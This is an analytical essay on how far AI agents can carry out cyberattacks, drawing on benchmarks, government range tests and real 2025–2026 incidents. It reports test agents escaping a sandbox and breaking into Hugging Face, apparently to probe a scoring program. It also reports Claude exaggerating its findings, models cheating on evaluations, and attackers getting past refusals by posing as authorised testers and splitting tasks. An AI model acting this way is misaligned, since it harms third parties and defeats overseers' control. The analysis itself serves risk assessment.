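The published evidence concerns exploits. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits for known vulnerabilities. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built another version of the test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, all disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities. In assessments led by experts, Astra built a chain of exploits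 that could run commands on a computer when someone opened a file in a hardened browser, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of a hardened operating system.

All of this is evidence for the zero-day condition. *Path to Astra* does not describe Astra attacking a hardened organisation from beginning to end. Even for zero-days, the evidence is weaker than the definition requires, because one browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems, and OpenAI does not say how much the experts steered the work. In its plain-language summary, OpenAI claims only that Astra needs no person "guiding each step", which is a weaker claim than needing no person at all.

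Irregular, which worked with OpenAI on its tests, concluded that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This seems to contradict OpenAI's grade. The two companies may have tested different products, or Irregular may set a higher bar for "fully hardened". Outsiders can't yet settle the question because Irregular is withholding the technical details, as some of the flaws may still be unpatched. The grade could still be sensible as a precaution. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) treats test results as a lower bound, since better instructions or longer runs might reveal more abilities. Waiting for proof on many critical systems would also delay the grade until the danger was already present.

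"Critical" describes what a model could do, so it does not correspond to any of the five levels of effect, which describe what has happened to the victims. An attacker could use the same "Critical" model for a quiet theft at level 1 or a stoppage at level 3. A zero-day in software that thousands of organisations share would make level 4 easier to reach, since the attacker would no longer need to steal an exploit from the NSA. The definition of "Critical" does not mention a government losing the ability to function.

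A model that falls well short of "Critical" can still help attackers stop a company's operations. Colonial Pipeline's attackers, for example, needed only one password for an old account. So it was a mistake to read the September announcement as confirming the June headlines, or to wait for it before starting to worry.

### How far to trust the scores

Ten runs are too few to measure a success rate precisely. If a model finishes 3 runs out of 10, the usual 95% interval for its true success rate is about 7% to 65%. For 6 out of 10, it is 26% to 88%. Two equally good models would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time, so judging by this range alone, the improvement between the two versions of Mythos Preview could be luck. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower makes that less likely. Even one success without cheating is enough to show that complete takeovers are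 possible.

More runs on The Last Ones would not show whether a model just happens to be good at attacking that one simulated company. Irregular has ten longer scenarios. Astra succeeded at least once on nine of them, with an average success rate of 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is some evidence that the result on The Last Ones isn't a fluke. Longer scenarios are also needed because, as Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* points out, models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put them in order or recover from their own errors.

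The test range also arguably favours the attacker, because AISI's experts placed the vulnerabilities in a sequence, so a route to the end always exists. In a real network the route might not exist, or might take so long to find that the attacker gives up. This is a good reason not to treat a 60% success rate on a range as 60% against real companies. The best evidence on the other side is that models also found flaws in AISI's own systems and in Irregular's unmodified products, where nobody had planned a route for them. But neither result gives a success rate for whole attacks on real companies.

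The large computing budget mostly doesn't weaken this evidence, because attackers could afford it. A run of 100 million tokens, 40 times the limit AISI uses for its shorter tasks, cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.6, according to AISI. If a model at that price succeeded in 3 runs out of 10, each takeover would cost less than $300 on average. Mythos may cost several times as much to run, but that would still be far less than the $4.4 million that Colonial paid. McFadyen and colleagues argue that small budgets are more misleading, because a model may fail only because it runs out of tokens, and newer models gain the most from larger budgets. They add that results at low budgets also show what attackers with few resources could do.

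AISI reported on its blog in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A model that reaches the goal through a mistake in the test may score without having the skill the test is meant to measure. Finding an unintended way in does show some talent for hacking, and real attackers can cheat too. But a shortcut that exists only in the testing software is no use against a company, so some scores may be too high unless AISI removed the affected runs.

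Finally, developers evaluate their own models. OpenAI wants customers to believe that Astra is powerful, and calling it dangerously capable can be good advertising. But OpenAI also had to delay parts of Astra's development and restrict access to its most advanced cyber functions, which a company would not do just for publicity. Irregular is only partly independent, since it ran its tests with OpenAI. AISI, a government body, has less to gain from a high score. Its results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 make a large further advance a few months later more plausible, though they don't verify OpenAI's claims about Astra.

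### What changes when there are defenders

AISI's ranges have no active defenders or defensive software, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. In April, AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks that it already had access to. AISI said it could not be sure whether the model could attack well-defended networks, and it planned new ranges with monitoring and real-time response. No post title on its blog up to 26 October 2026 mentions results from such a range.

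A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model completes 60% of runs on an undefended range of 32 steps. Now suppose the range has defenders who, for simplicity, have the same chance at every step of noticing the intruder and throwing it out.

| Chance of ejection per step | Chance of surviving 32 steps | Overall success |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 60% |
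| 2% | 52% | 31% |
| 5% | 19% | 12% |
| 10% | 3% | 2% |

An AI with the same score on the range could succeed against a third of defended companies or against almost none. The simple model may underestimate its success, because an AI that knew it could be caught might move more quietly than one that had no reason to. It may also overestimate it, because an intruder who has been caught can't simply start again, as an AI can on the range. The company will probably have changed its passwords and closed the hole.

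The best available clue about stealth comes from Irregular's evasion tasks, which Astra solved 52% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. Astra was clearly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding vulnerabilities and completing long scenarios, but essentially no better at evasion. This is only one small group of tasks. If the pattern holds elsewhere, the tests without defenders have measured the abilities that are improving fastest and left out one that is barely improving, so the range results exaggerate how quickly the danger to defended companies is growing.

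Real operations can also take an expert weeks or months, far longer than 20 hours, according to Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*. It also mentions a recent case in which a group of agents kept up an intrusion for several days. Maersk had some 49,000 computers, over two thousand times as many as The Last Ones, but the difference in size probably matters less than it seems, because an intruder who obtains an administrator's password may be able to use it on most of them.

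These test results don't contradict the NCSC's judgement of May 2025 that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027, though they came closer to doing so than the NCSC probably expected. A run on The Last Ones starts after the break-in and meets no resistance, while an advanced attack on a defended target would have to break in and overcome the target's defences.

Many organisations, however, resemble the test range more than a defended target. The dental practice and the small parts supplier have nobody watching the network at night, and some of their software is probably out of date. The lack of defenders in the tests is a much weaker objection for organisations like these, and the tests support the first premise fairly directly once an attacker has a way in. For a bank or a ministry with a competent security team, the tests justify serious concern, but they don't yet justify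 believing that a model could take it over unaided.

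## What AI has done in real intrusions

Outside AISI's test ranges, attackers have to break in first, and someone may be watching. By early December 2026, AI agents had still helped people break into hundreds of real organisations, and in a few cases had broken in without being asked. Nearly all the known harm was data theft. No AI-led attack had been publicly confirmed to have stopped an organisation's main work for days (level 3), though a couple of incidents may have come close.

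### The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported

In September 2025 Anthropic caught a hacking group using Claude Code against about 30 organisations at once. It published the case in November and said the Chinese state sponsored the group, which it named GTG-1002. *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, lists large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies among the targets. People directed the campaign and approved the main decisions. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the operation, including finding weaknesses, stealing passwords and extracting data. Some of the intrusions succeeded, and the reported harm was theft, which is level 1.

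If the 80 to 90% figure measures working time, a person who used to run one campaign could run five to ten, because each would need only a fifth to a tenth of the human time. The figure does not mean that Claude could have carried out 80 to 90% of such campaigns alone. If everything else depended on a few decisions made by people, an AI might have achieved nothing without them.

Outside experts were sceptical. Anthropic published no technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, so other defenders could not check whether they had seen the same group. Dan Tentler, the founder of a security company, doubted that attackers could get so much more out of the model than everyone else could. Anthropic also gains from a reputation for powerful models, but it admitted that Claude had exaggerated its findings and had sometimes claimed to have passwords that did not work, which it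 would be unlikely to include if the report were only marketing. The basic claim, that an agent did most of the hands-on work, looks more credible now because other witnesses have since described similar attacks, though Anthropic is still the only source for the exact percentage.

### Individual hackers with AI assistants

Early in 2026, a hacker used Claude to attack Mexican government agencies and stole tax records and voter information, NDTV reported, citing Bloomberg. This was again level 1, although such a theft can harm the people in the files for years.

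At about the same time, a Russian-speaking hacker got into more than 600 firewalls in 55 countries in five weeks. Amazon found the campaign, and Phonandroid's *Ce hacker a utilisé l'IA pour attaquer 55 pays en cinq semaines* describes it. The hacker targeted devices that had weak passwords and could be reached by anyone over the internet, and he used no unknown flaws. He had AI models write his tools and draw up plans for moving further into the networks. Amazon judged his skill to be average and thought AI had greatly amplified it. His tools also looked for backup servers, which suggests he was preparing for ransomware, because a victim with working backups has less reason to pay. The reported harm was stolen configurations and passwords.

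Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes about a dozen AI agents that worked inside a customer's network in May, where they wrote malicious programs and tested them against three security products, producing nearly 80 modules. The same operator later used the results to deploy ransomware and steal data. The AI made the tools, but a person apparently ran the attack. The effect could have ranged from level 1 to level 3, depending on how much the ransomware encrypted and how quickly the victim recovered.

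### ARTEX

These attackers had to put together their own methods. In July 2026 a developer who called himself Autumn-27 published ARTEX, a free program that does much of that work. It is a tool for penetration testing, in which a security team attacks a network with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. ARTEX relies on AI models from other companies and coordinates several agents, which explore a target, break in and take data with little human help.

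On 13 November the FBI warned that criminals and other attackers had used ARTEX since at least August against banks, governments, hospitals, energy companies and others. In some intrusions, they had gone from first targeting a victim to gaining privileged access in under three hours. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*, the FBI found that attackers mostly ran it on cheap Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. Most of these attackers evidently did not need the frontier models that the Five Eyes leaders had warned about.

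Autumn-27 withdrew ARTEX on 8 October and denied any part in the attacks, but copies kept circulating. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels open to the internet. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* notes that nobody knows how many belonged to criminals.

The known campaigns are large. The table uses the figures in iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*.

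| Campaign | Targets | Known result | Main witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConnectWise, a supplier of cloud backup | over 2,250 customers' Microsoft 365 environments | at least 162 compromised | Microsoft and Huntress, a security company |
| Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group | over 200 organisations in 14 countries | at least 9 compromised | CrowdStrike |
| Korean banks | Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana | data on about 67,000 people exposed | FBI |
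| A gang in South Korea | over 90 organisations | about 8.2 million records stolen | Korean police, who arrested seven suspects |

Some news reports have inflated these numbers. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the ConnectWise attackers had gained access to more than 2,250 customers, but the FBI statement quoted in Anews' *FBI warns hackers using AI-powered tool to automate cyberattacks worldwide* (2026) describes only "attempted authentication", meaning that the attackers tried to log in to that many. The 162 confirmed victims are about 7% of the attempts, though Huntress probably could not see all the victims. For Vapor Panda, The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* gives about 140 breached targets in 11 days, while iAfrica gives at least nine. Both cite CrowdStrike, so one figure may count individual systems and the other whole organisations. A reader would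 put the tool's success rate at 70% using 140 out of 200, but at 4.5% using nine.

Such a tool could still do harm with a low success rate, because an attacker who can try 2,250 entry points in one campaign needs only a few of them to work.

The European Commission also confirmed that attackers using ARTEX had broken into its staff, medical and translation systems, according to *ИИ-агенты взломали критическую инфраструктуру Швейцарии* (2026), a Russian news report. This is the clearest example of attackers using ARTEX to break into a government body. Losing control of medical files is serious, but it doesn't stop an institution from governing.

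### What European agencies saw in November

Florian Schütz, director of Switzerland's cyber security agency, said in a broadcast interview on 26 November that attackers had used AI agents against five Swiss organisations in recent days. Four of the attacks succeeded, including two of the three against operators of critical infrastructure. Schütz reported no major disruption, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). The agency has not named the victims or the attackers, and it mentioned ARTEX only as an example of the kind of tool involved.

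Four of the five attacks succeeded, a far higher rate than 7%, but organisations are more likely to notice and report an attack that succeeded. The smaller Swiss companies came forward voluntarily, and few would tell the government about an attempt that their firewall stopped. The five cases are therefore weak evidence of how often such attacks succeed. They do show that agents can get into organisations that supply essential services, and the evidence comes from a public agency with no product to sell.

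Critical infrastructure operators in Switzerland must report cyberattacks within 24 hours. They filed 164 reports, nearly one a day, in the first six months of that rule in 2025, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland recorded 164 cyber attacks in last 6 months*. Three attacks by AI agents within a few days would be a noticeable share of the reports for those days, though probably still a minority.

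Other countries' agencies reported similar things in the same week. Italy's incident response team had watched agents break into a large number of systems within a few hours. The British NCSC had seen "a marked rise in AI-assisted cyber attacks" since September. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reported that the NCSC also said some incidents had made services unavailable, which is level 2. The NCSC did not say the attackers intended this. ARTEX sends a lot of conspicuous traffic, so some services may have failed under the load.

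In November Google reported the case that comes closest to an attack without a human. It had found a server where a program called exploit_agent ran around the clock, using several AI models to study newly published patches, turn them into exploits and attack websites that had not yet updated. No person approved the individual attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*. But somebody had built the system, and records on the server suggested an interest in French media and education sites. Google said it had never before seen attackers fully automate this work.

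The same server held data stolen from victims, so at least one break-in had succeeded. It also held other hacking tools, so the stolen data does not prove that exploit_agent obtained it unaided. IT-Administrator's *Google warnt* mentions that Google also found many AI-written exploits that did not work.

The NCSC's May 2025 judgement that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027 still holds despite this, but only because it was limited to "advanced" attacks. Attacking websites that have missed an update is one of the simpler things hackers do.

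### Intrusions that nobody ordered

AI developers have also caused break-ins by accident. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, in an environment meant to be sealed off. The agents escaped and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They used exposed passwords and software flaws, according to Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks*. METR, which investigated independently, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked. OpenAI's staff had told the agents to hack, but hadn't told them to target Hugging Face.

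This case was level 1. It is among the best documented because the company responsible, the victim and outside investigators all published accounts. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, accusing it of inadequate safeguards and of misleading the public. OpenAI rejected the accusations.

Anthropic announced on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations, in some cases as early as April, during tests it had set up wrongly. Anadolu Agency reported that Mythos 5 had also released a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google and Meta also reached real systems during tests that summer. In most of these cases, the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords.

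These accidents are in some ways better evidence than the criminal cases of what the models can do. The developers have complete records, so nobody has to guess whether AI was involved or how much a person helped. Part of the objection that test ranges contain planted weaknesses also doesn't apply to the accidents, since nobody had planted any at Hugging Face. And a technology company is presumably harder to break into than a dental practice.

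But they do not show that agents can take over a well-defended company. The agents reached only parts of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face noticed the attack and disclosed it on 16 July, though it could not tell who the attacker was. Four days later, OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. Few criminals could run 1,200 agents on OpenAI's unreleased models.

### 7,500 extortion cases and no AI in charge

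*The AI cyber threat is already here* (Wilson, 2026), a Financial Times analysis, gives a much calmer picture. It cites figures from Charl van der Walt, head of security research at Orange Cyberdefense, part of the French telecoms group. His team tracks cyber extortion, in which criminals steal data to sell it or to demand a ransom. The team counted about 1,500 cases in 2020, 7,100 in 2025 and 7,500 in the first nine months of 2026, according to Antena 3, which published the analysis in Romanian. Some of the attackers may have used AI tools to some extent, but none of the 7,500 cases was an automated attack led by AI.

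Extortion is the crime most likely to stop a business, so this is the most useful count available for the June forecast. It suggests that nearly all the businesses hackers took down in the first nine months of 2026 were attacked by human criminals. But the number of cases per month rose 41%, from about 590 in 2025 to about 830 in 2026. AI may have contributed by making ordinary criminals more productive, but cases had been growing for years, and the count doesn't show how much of the rise is due to AI.

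British figures don't show a surge before September either. The NCSC handled 80 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2026, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, down from 204 the year before, though the NCSC may have changed how it classifies them. Martin also reported in late September that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks to match the record number of patches.

Orange's count stops in September, so it is good evidence about the months before agent tools became common but almost none about the months after. The FBI traces malicious use of ARTEX back only to August, the marked rise the NCSC reported began in September, and the Swiss cases are from November.

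Marcus Hutchins, the British researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware in 2017, told the Financial Times that hackers mainly use AI for phishing, which means tricking people into handing over their passwords. He said most attackers have no reason to spend time and money on zero-days when phishing gets them in for free, which is a reason to expect their methods to stay much the same. He made an exception for the most capable states, which he suspects of stockpiling zero-days for later.

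The autumn attacks didn't depend on zero-days, though Hutchins is probably right about those. The agents mostly exploited old weaknesses such as leaked passwords, configuration mistakes and missing updates. Exploiting these, like phishing, costs an attacker almost nothing, so a criminal who cares only about cost might well choose an agent too.

He also argues, in *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) on his blog MalwareTech, that automated attacks are nothing new. The Morris worm spread by itself in 1988, as did WannaCry and, a few weeks later, NotPetya. He accuses security vendors of presenting speed as an AI invention to sell AI defences. He is right that automated attacks predate AI agents, but his argument doesn't fully cover those agents. A worm repeats the methods its author gave it, while the Swiss agency describes agents that switch methods when a defence stops them.

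*Κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, a Greek article on enikos.gr that draws on the Washington Post, describes an incident that would be the kind of attack Orange had not found. David Kennedy, a former NSA hacker, said that more than 30 AI agents had overwhelmed a company's defences, stolen its data and locked its files for ransom within 14 minutes. If he is right, the attack was at least close to level 2 and possibly level 3. But the company is unnamed, and one expert's description isn't enough to establish what the agents did by themselves or how long the company's work stopped.

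### How anyone knows that AI was involved

A stolen file looks the same whether a person or an AI agent took it, so investigators have to infer the use of AI from other evidence. Each method of doing this misses a different set of attacks.

A model's developer can read its customers' requests, which is how Anthropic found GTG-1002. Nobody can do this when attackers run an open-weight model on their own computers. DeepSeek's models dominate ARTEX use, so Western developers probably see only a small part of it.

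Investigators sometimes find the attackers' own machines, as Google did with exploit_agent. These machines provide strong evidence, but mainly about careless attackers. Police may get similar evidence from the computers of suspects they arrest.

Amazon runs decoy systems that attract attackers and record what they do. Between 3 October and 5 November, these decoys recorded AI agents searching for passwords to commercial AI services. IBTimes UK reports that Amazon had only moderate confidence that the agents' tool was ARTEX, and could not verify what the agents claimed to have achieved elsewhere. Amazon was right to be cautious about those claims, because Claude had exaggerated its successes in the GTG-1002 campaign.

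Everyone else must rely on traces in the victim's network or in the attacker's programs. Fast, varied requests may suggest an agent, although older scanning tools are fast too. Code may have the style of an AI model, but honest programmers and human hackers now also use AI to write code. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) quotes Google as saying that the tools "trade stealth for velocity", which makes the traces fairly easy to see at the moment. If the tools become stealthier, the number of detected AI attacks could fall while the real number rises.

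The gaps in detection affect how much Orange's zero can prove. Suppose that a share *p* of the 7,500 cases were really led by AI, and that analysts could recognise a fraction *q* of those. They would expect to find 7,500 × *p* × *q* of them, and the chance of finding none is about e^(−7,500*pq*). That chance falls to 5% when the expected number is 3. The largest number of AI-led cases that fits reasonably well with finding none is therefore:

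| Fraction that analysts would recognise | Largest plausible share | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.04% | 3 |
| 10% | 0.4% | 30 |
| 1% | 4% | 300 |

Nobody knows what fraction of AI-run attacks analysts would have recognised. If Orange collected its cases from the websites where gangs name their victims, as it has in the past, it may have had little evidence about many of them. But even if analysts would have recognised only one in a hundred AI-run attacks, at least 96% of the cases had a person in charge.

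The answer also depends on what counts as an AI attack. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, thinks it's safe to assume that all attackers now use AI in some way, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. By that definition, Orange's count of AI attacks would be close to 7,500 instead of zero. Hultquist and van der Walt don't really disagree, because Hultquist is talking about any use of AI and van der Walt is talking about attacks in which AI takes the lead.

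The number of known cases is lower than the real number because many victims never learn how the intruder got in, and those that do often don't report it unless the law requires them to.

Vendors and victims, however, can have reasons to exaggerate AI's role. Google announced an AI defence product alongside its November findings, and a victim may find it less embarrassing to blame an unstoppable AI than an unchanged password. American officials attributed that month's failures in Microsoft's email, American air traffic and an NSA network to a rush to install updates, though many people blamed AI hackers. TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'* reported in early December that AI-assisted attackers had breached the CIA and Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. These cases may prove important, but the descriptions so far have too little detail to show what the AI did.

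Under-counting is probably the larger error for break-ins, because a quiet theft that nobody traces to an agent doesn't make the news. It is probably a smaller error for stoppages, because a carmaker cannot hide that it has built no cars for five weeks, and investigators spend far longer on such a case than on a copied database. AI might have had a hidden part in some known stoppage, but it is much less likely that agents stopped several large companies by themselves without anyone finding out.

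### The levels reached so far

Level 1 is beyond reasonable doubt. Developers, police, security companies and several governments have described breaches in which AI agents did much of the work, and they are unlikely to all be wrong.

The evidence for level 2 is weaker. It rests mainly on the NCSC's remark about unavailable services, with no named victim or duration. I still count level 2 as documented, because the NCSC deals with victims directly and the claim is modest.

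Level 3 remains unconfirmed. The best candidates are Kennedy's anonymous company and the ransomware victim that Sophos described. There may be more by now, since Reuters, as summarised by TechRadar, reported that security firms were struggling to keep up with requests for help by the end of November. When one American company wanted to pay, the gang said it was too busy and would come back later.

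No AI-led attack is publicly known to have reached level 4 or 5. In the ConnectWise attack, as in NotPetya, the attackers reached many organisations through one supplier. But a compromised customer that carries on working is a level 1 case, and having 162 of them does not raise the level.

The agents may be able to do worse than this. Spies want to stay unnoticed, thieves of bank data need the bank to keep running, and the agents at Hugging Face were not trying to wreck anything. The cases are good evidence that AI agents can break into organisations with old, unrepaired weaknesses, including some that supply essential services. They provide much less evidence about how many of those organisations the attackers could have shut down if they had wanted to.

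## Who will have the capability, and who would use it

The attackers of 2026 mostly wanted data, so how much more harm AI agents do depends partly on who else gets capable models and what those people want. Developers and governments have tried to keep the best models away from attackers, but this has delayed attackers by months at most. Motive is harder to measure. Many people have always been willing to halt one company's operations for money, but few have been willing and able to do this to many organisations at once, and even fewer to do it to a state.

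### Keeping the best models from attackers

The simplest restriction is to give a model only to people the developer trusts, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April 2026. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, explain that the company expected other models to reach the same ability eventually and wanted to give defenders a head start.

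When a developer sells a model to the public, it relies instead on training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and banning customers caught misusing it. Attackers get around these safeguards mainly by hiding what a request is for. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign told Claude they were doing authorised security tests and split the attack into harmless-looking tasks. This worked until Anthropic noticed the requests and closed the accounts.

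Stealing a model's files would remove that protection. There seems to be no publicly confirmed theft of a frontier model. But in 2023 Meta gave the files of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and someone posted them online within about a week. A thief would still need expensive hardware to run a frontier model, so theft is a more realistic route for a state than for a small gang. A state might also keep the theft secret, leaving outsiders unaware that the restriction had failed.

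### The American order of June 2026

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The order came in a letter from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). DW reported that Anthropic had released the two models three days earlier, Fable 5 to the general public and Mythos 5 mostly to vetted organisations.

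The order applied equally to an Australian security engineer and a Chinese spy, and it included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer to be sure of complying, although, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out, the order did not require a general shutdown. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and told AI companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

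The full suspension of Mythos was brief. Officials had allowed a limited return of the Mythos models by late June, according to eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*, which cites Axios.

The order may have kept some foreign attackers from using Fable 5 for a few weeks, but it had no effect on models from other countries. On 16 June, four days after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's control. South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* described the shutdown as an opening for Chinese competitors. If customers who lost Fable 5 moved to models that nobody can monitor or switch off, the order may have slightly weakened control over who uses AI for hacking.

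### How far behind the open models are

Safeguards on an open-weight model are easy to bypass. Z.ai trained its next model, GLM-5.3, to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, but Baptista and Chen report that critics say such protections are harder to enforce once a model has been downloaded. Fasano and colleagues got past them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but other testers had similar results. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI. The developer also cannot withdraw the model, because it cannot delete other people's copies.

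For most attackers, the delay before open models catch up with closed ones matters more than any rule about closed models. In July 2026, AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. Through most of 2025, the delay had been 6 to 10 months. AISI measured the delay by matching each open model to a closed model with similar results and counting the months between their releases.

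On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On AISI's simulated networks, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. V4-Pro did worse there than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older, so its lag on whole attacks was longer than seven months. The published range therefore describes GLM-5.2, not V4-Pro.

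The estimate has other weaknesses. Only 8 of the 70 tasks were at the expert level, so it mostly measures how fast open models acquire ordinary skills. It may also slightly underrate the open models, because AISI didn't try hard to get the best out of them. On the other hand, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggests in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that open models can look strong on narrow tests but generalise less well, which would fit their larger gap on the simulated networks.

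If the delay stays at 4 to 7 months, a capability that a closed model first showed in April 2026 would be openly available between August and November 2026, and one first shown in September 2026 between January and April 2027.

The extrapolation assumes that the delay stays the same after a sudden jump. AISI warned that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The extrapolation also assumes that the leading open developers keep publishing their files. On 14 August Z.ai announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's files for two weeks of further safety work because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks hardly matter in a forecast with a three-month range. But a company that delays a release for safety reasons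 could also cancel one, and if the few leading open developers did so, the extrapolation would fail.

Cost is unlikely to add much to the delay. At advertised prices, a full-length attempt on one of AISI's networks cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the Claude models they resembled.

### Whether the first date held

In April, Mythos Preview did two new things: it took over a whole simulated company, and it built sophisticated exploits without help. Some open models have come close to the first, and others to the second.

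Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, came out in July, and Moonshot planned to publish the model's files by July 27. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that K3 took over the simulated company in 1 of 10 attempts. That was slightly earlier than the extrapolation implies. But K3 averaged 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview, and it was poor at exploits. On ExploitBench's 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, it never managed to run an attacker's own code, while the best closed models did so on 20 flaws on average.

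GLM-5.3 was much better at exploits. Z.ai delayed the release of the model's files by two weeks, to about the end of August. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that on the same benchmark, with ten attempts per flaw, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. A difference of six could easily be due to chance. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash used public information about two known flaws to build a working browser exploit, which cost $20.40 and took 20 minutes of a person's attention.

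Other measures put GLM-5.3 further behind. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry for the research institute Epoch AI, scores models on an index and finds GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August, that would be January or February, before Mythos Preview. The American standards institute NIST, which includes CAISI, estimated the gap at about four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

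Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attacks with many dependent stages, and the model completed three at least once. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but that closed models had begun to make this kind of progress with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. In about 80% of the successful bug-finding runs that Irregular examined, GLM-5.3 had used code it remembered from training. Closed models also do this, which means that some tests partly measure memory.

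On balance, the first date in the forecast was right for building exploits. It was right for taking over a network only in the weak sense that one open model has done it once in ten tries, on a test network without defenders.

For cruder attacks, there may be no delay. A Security, an Israeli company, tested models on web applications with planted flaws and reported in November that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws, more than GPT-5.6 Sol or any other closed model it tried. Finding each confirmed flaw cost $0.81 with DeepSeek's model and at least $9.54 with the closed models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. The test included no Anthropic model, and the costs exclude parts of a full scan. Still, the results help explain why most ARTEX users chose DeepSeek's Flash models.

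The second date is more worrying because of what September's models can do. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reported that in every run it completed, Astra took over a simulated network with strong security controls and no planted attack route. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) cautions that nobody was watching the network, the developer's safeguards were off, and a mistake in a router gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. Even so, if the delay holds, anyone could download a model with this ability by April 2027. Irregular's results are a reason to expect that open models will take longer to manage an attack with so many stages.

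### What criminals want

Ransomware gangs make money by stopping a company's work, so the motive for level 3 is already common. Cheaper attacks give more people a reason to try.

Gangs have more reason to hesitate over attacks that anger a powerful government. After its attack halted Colonial Pipeline in May 2021, the DarkSide gang said it wanted money, not trouble for society, and promised to check its partners' targets. It lost control of its servers within days, and American investigators later recovered about $2.3 million of the ransom.

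This did not deter another gang, REvil. Two months later it broke into software from Kaseya, which many IT suppliers used to manage their customers' computers, and encrypted the files of up to 1,500 businesses. The Swedish supermarket chain Coop closed hundreds of shops. REvil demanded $70 million for a key to unlock all the files, so criminals can have a financial motive for an attack at level 4. An American court later sentenced one of the attackers to more than 13 years in prison.

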